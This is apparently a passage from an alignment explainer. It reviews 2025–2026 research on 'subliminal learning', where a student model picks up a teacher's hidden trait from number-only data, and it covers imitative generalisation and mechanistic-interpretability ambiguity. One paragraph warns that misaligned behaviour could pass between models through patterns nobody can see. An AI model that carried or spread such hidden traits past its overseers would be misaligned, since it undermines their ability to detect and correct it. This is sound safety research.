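A student can also pick up something of its teacher's internal workings without anyone specifying what to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a language model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number from its output and train a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy is then more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) says that the original experiments found this only when the two models had the same weights before either learned the trait or the numbers.

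Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a single training step, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive in a related form. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same parameters. The teacher takes a small step, Δ, of gradient descent on some loss, such as one that is low for a model that likes cats. This changes its outputs on an unrelated input by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. The student still gives the old outputs, so JΔ is also the error it has to correct. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's step is

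Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. Because the teacher's step followed the gradient of the cat loss downhill, a small enough step by the student also lowers that loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation. The unrelated input can be anything.

A toy model has only two parameters, u and v. Its output on a question about numbers is 2u + v, and its liking for cats is u + v. The teacher starts as this model and raises both parameters by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.3 and its liking for cats by 0.2. If a student starts with the same parameters as the teacher did, gradient descent can match the teacher's new number output by raising u by 0.12 and v by 0.06. The student's liking for cats then rises by 0.18, though it has seen only numbers. A second student starts with u 0.9 higher and v 1.2 lower than the teacher's starting values. Its number output is 0.3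 above the trained teacher's, so training lowers both parameters and its liking for cats falls by 0.18. Most of the error this student corrects comes from the difference in starting points, not from what the teacher learned. In a real network with different starting weights, the same parameter may also do a different job.

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the overlap lasts. They gave a digit-recognition network three extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained it as a teacher on only the ten ordinary outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student recognised real digits with 55.28% accuracy on average, although it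 had never trained on a digit or a label.

The overlap between the two gradients was positive at about 78% of the steps, but it was tiny. Their average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each update whenever it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.14%, about chance level, but the student matched the three extra outputs just as well as before. Two students can therefore have nearly the same imitation loss but differ greatly in what else they learned from the teacher.

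Researchers now disagree about whether transfer requires shared starting weights. Li, Ying and colleagues found that it did in the digit experiment. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to expect this result, because a student can recover the right trait from a shift in the numbers only if it has the same internal structures linking the two as the teacher. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between language models with different starting weights, different pretraining data and even different designs.

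In the experiments with number lists, transfer was usually much weaker between different models. A student passed the test if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students with the teacher's base model passed, with a median rise in probability of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each token, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

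Some of this transfer may be ordinary learning from outputs. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists that preserved only how often the teacher used each number, and in Pythia these lists still transferred 40–92% of the teacher's animal preference. Full probabilities can also include the probability of the animal's name, even if the name never appears in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply.

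The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a common technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, transfer was strongest for additions of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that transfer was usually absent when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it in one small model. LoRA therefore seems to help a great deal, but it isn't strictly necessary.

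Feng and colleagues expected penalties for changing the model to suppress the effect, but the penalties strengthened it, as did more data. The researchers suggest that a bias towards simplicity may be responsible. That makes sense if one small internal change, such as stronger activation of the concept of cats, accounts for many slight shifts in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes evidence for such a change. The teacher's instructions act much like a single vector added to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector. When the two share a base model, simplicity bias may therefore help the student reconstruct something that is barely detectable in the data, instead of leaving it out.

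This can't help anyone copy a person, because a person has no initial weights for a network to share. It matters more when models learn from other models. Kitkana and Arora warn that a student could inherit misaligned behaviour even from data that contain no misaligned outputs. If developers train every round of imitative amplification from the same base model, M₂ starts with the same weights as M₁, and M₁'s answers help shape M₂'s training data. The human in between would change those answers but might not remove a pattern that nobody can see. Distilling into a student with random starting weights gives more protection, as it did against suppressed knowledge, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest it is incomplete.

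### Letting people judge the explanation

A person can't give a network her weights, but she can say which explanations of the data she finds plausible. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a simplified account of a proposal by Christiano, uses these judgements in place of the network's own bias. In its example, every husky in a set of labelled dog photographs stands on snow, and the developers want to label other photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. A network might learn to label any picture with many white pixels in its lower half as a husky. That rule fits the labelled photographs as well as the one a person would expect, which is that the label refers to the large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

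The method looks for a set of written instructions, z, that people find plausible and that would lead them to the right labels. It works roughly as follows:

1. Ask people how plausible various instructions are, and train a model to imitate their judgements.
2. Ask people how likely each label is for a photograph if they follow given instructions, and train a model to imitate these answers too.
3. Search for the instructions with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where P(z) is how plausible people find z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to label y for photograph x under z. Keep collecting judgements as the search reaches new kinds of instructions.
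4. Give people the winning instructions, have them label some of the new photographs, and train a model to imitate those labels.

Suppose people give the wolf-like dog rule a probability of 1 in 100 and the white pixel rule 1 in a million. If both fit the labels equally well, the dog rule's log probability is higher by ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The pixel rule would come out ahead only if its log-likelihood on the data were higher by more than that. This is the same trade-off as in the free energy formula, except that people's judgment of plausibility replaces the learning coefficient. In step 4, the final model trains on the same kinds of photograph that it will label in use, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from snow to grass.

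The method copies how people generalise, which helps only if their expectations are right. Someone who saw the summation program's first 1,000 answers would probably find an exception at 1,001 very implausible, so a search guided by her judgement would arrive at the plain sum, as a network would.

The proposal is presented as more of a research idea than an algorithm. The hardest part is choosing a form for z. Text is easy to read, but there is no gradient to guide a search through long texts, and some knowledge is hard to put into words. People may recognise a breed without being able to say how, and it is even less clear how anyone would write instructions for predicting protein folding. A useful z could also be too long for one person to read. The proposal suggests using amplification or debate to help, but this would again raise questions about whether those methods are safe.

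Another option is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would then judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. Someone might label a snow detector as a husky detector, and the training photographs wouldn't reveal the mistake. A person could notice it by seeing that the detector responds strongly to snow and not at all to ears or fur. But people would have to understand the network well enough to tell a true note from a false one.

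### Checking whether the process matches

Even with complete access to a network, researchers may not be able to identify a single mechanism behind its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple true-or-false functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different sets of connections could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single set could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests of whether the network's internal states had the effects each algorithm predicted, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

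The "A and B" network is a mild example. After interchange training, we can describe it as storing A and B separately and checking both, or as counting the true inputs, with h₁ + h₂ as the count, and checking whether there are two. If we swap in the count from another input, the network gives that input's answer, as a counting program would, so both descriptions pass. They hardly conflict, since they describe the same arithmetic at different levels of detail, but a researcher who had tested only one might have concluded that it was the only algorithm that fit.

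If two descriptions of a network always predict the same outputs, a developer needs to tell them apart only when something depends on the computation itself, such as how the network will respond to further training. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework in which an explanation should meet several complementary criteria instead of one. For instance, a developer could require a description to predict the effects of swaps, the outputs on unusual inputs and the results of a little more training.

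These checks still depend on which inputs the developer tries. Geiger and colleagues note that large networks have too many pairs of inputs to test every swap, so researchers usually test a sample. If a tester draws the summation program's inputs only from 1 to 1,000, the variable that records whether n is a multiple of 1,001 is always "no". Every swap then replaces one "no" with another, so an imitator without the exception passes every test. Someone who can read the demonstrator's code would see the check and add 1,001 to the tests. If the demonstrator is human, there is no code to read, so the developers would have to guess which situations might bring out a restraint they have never seen her use.
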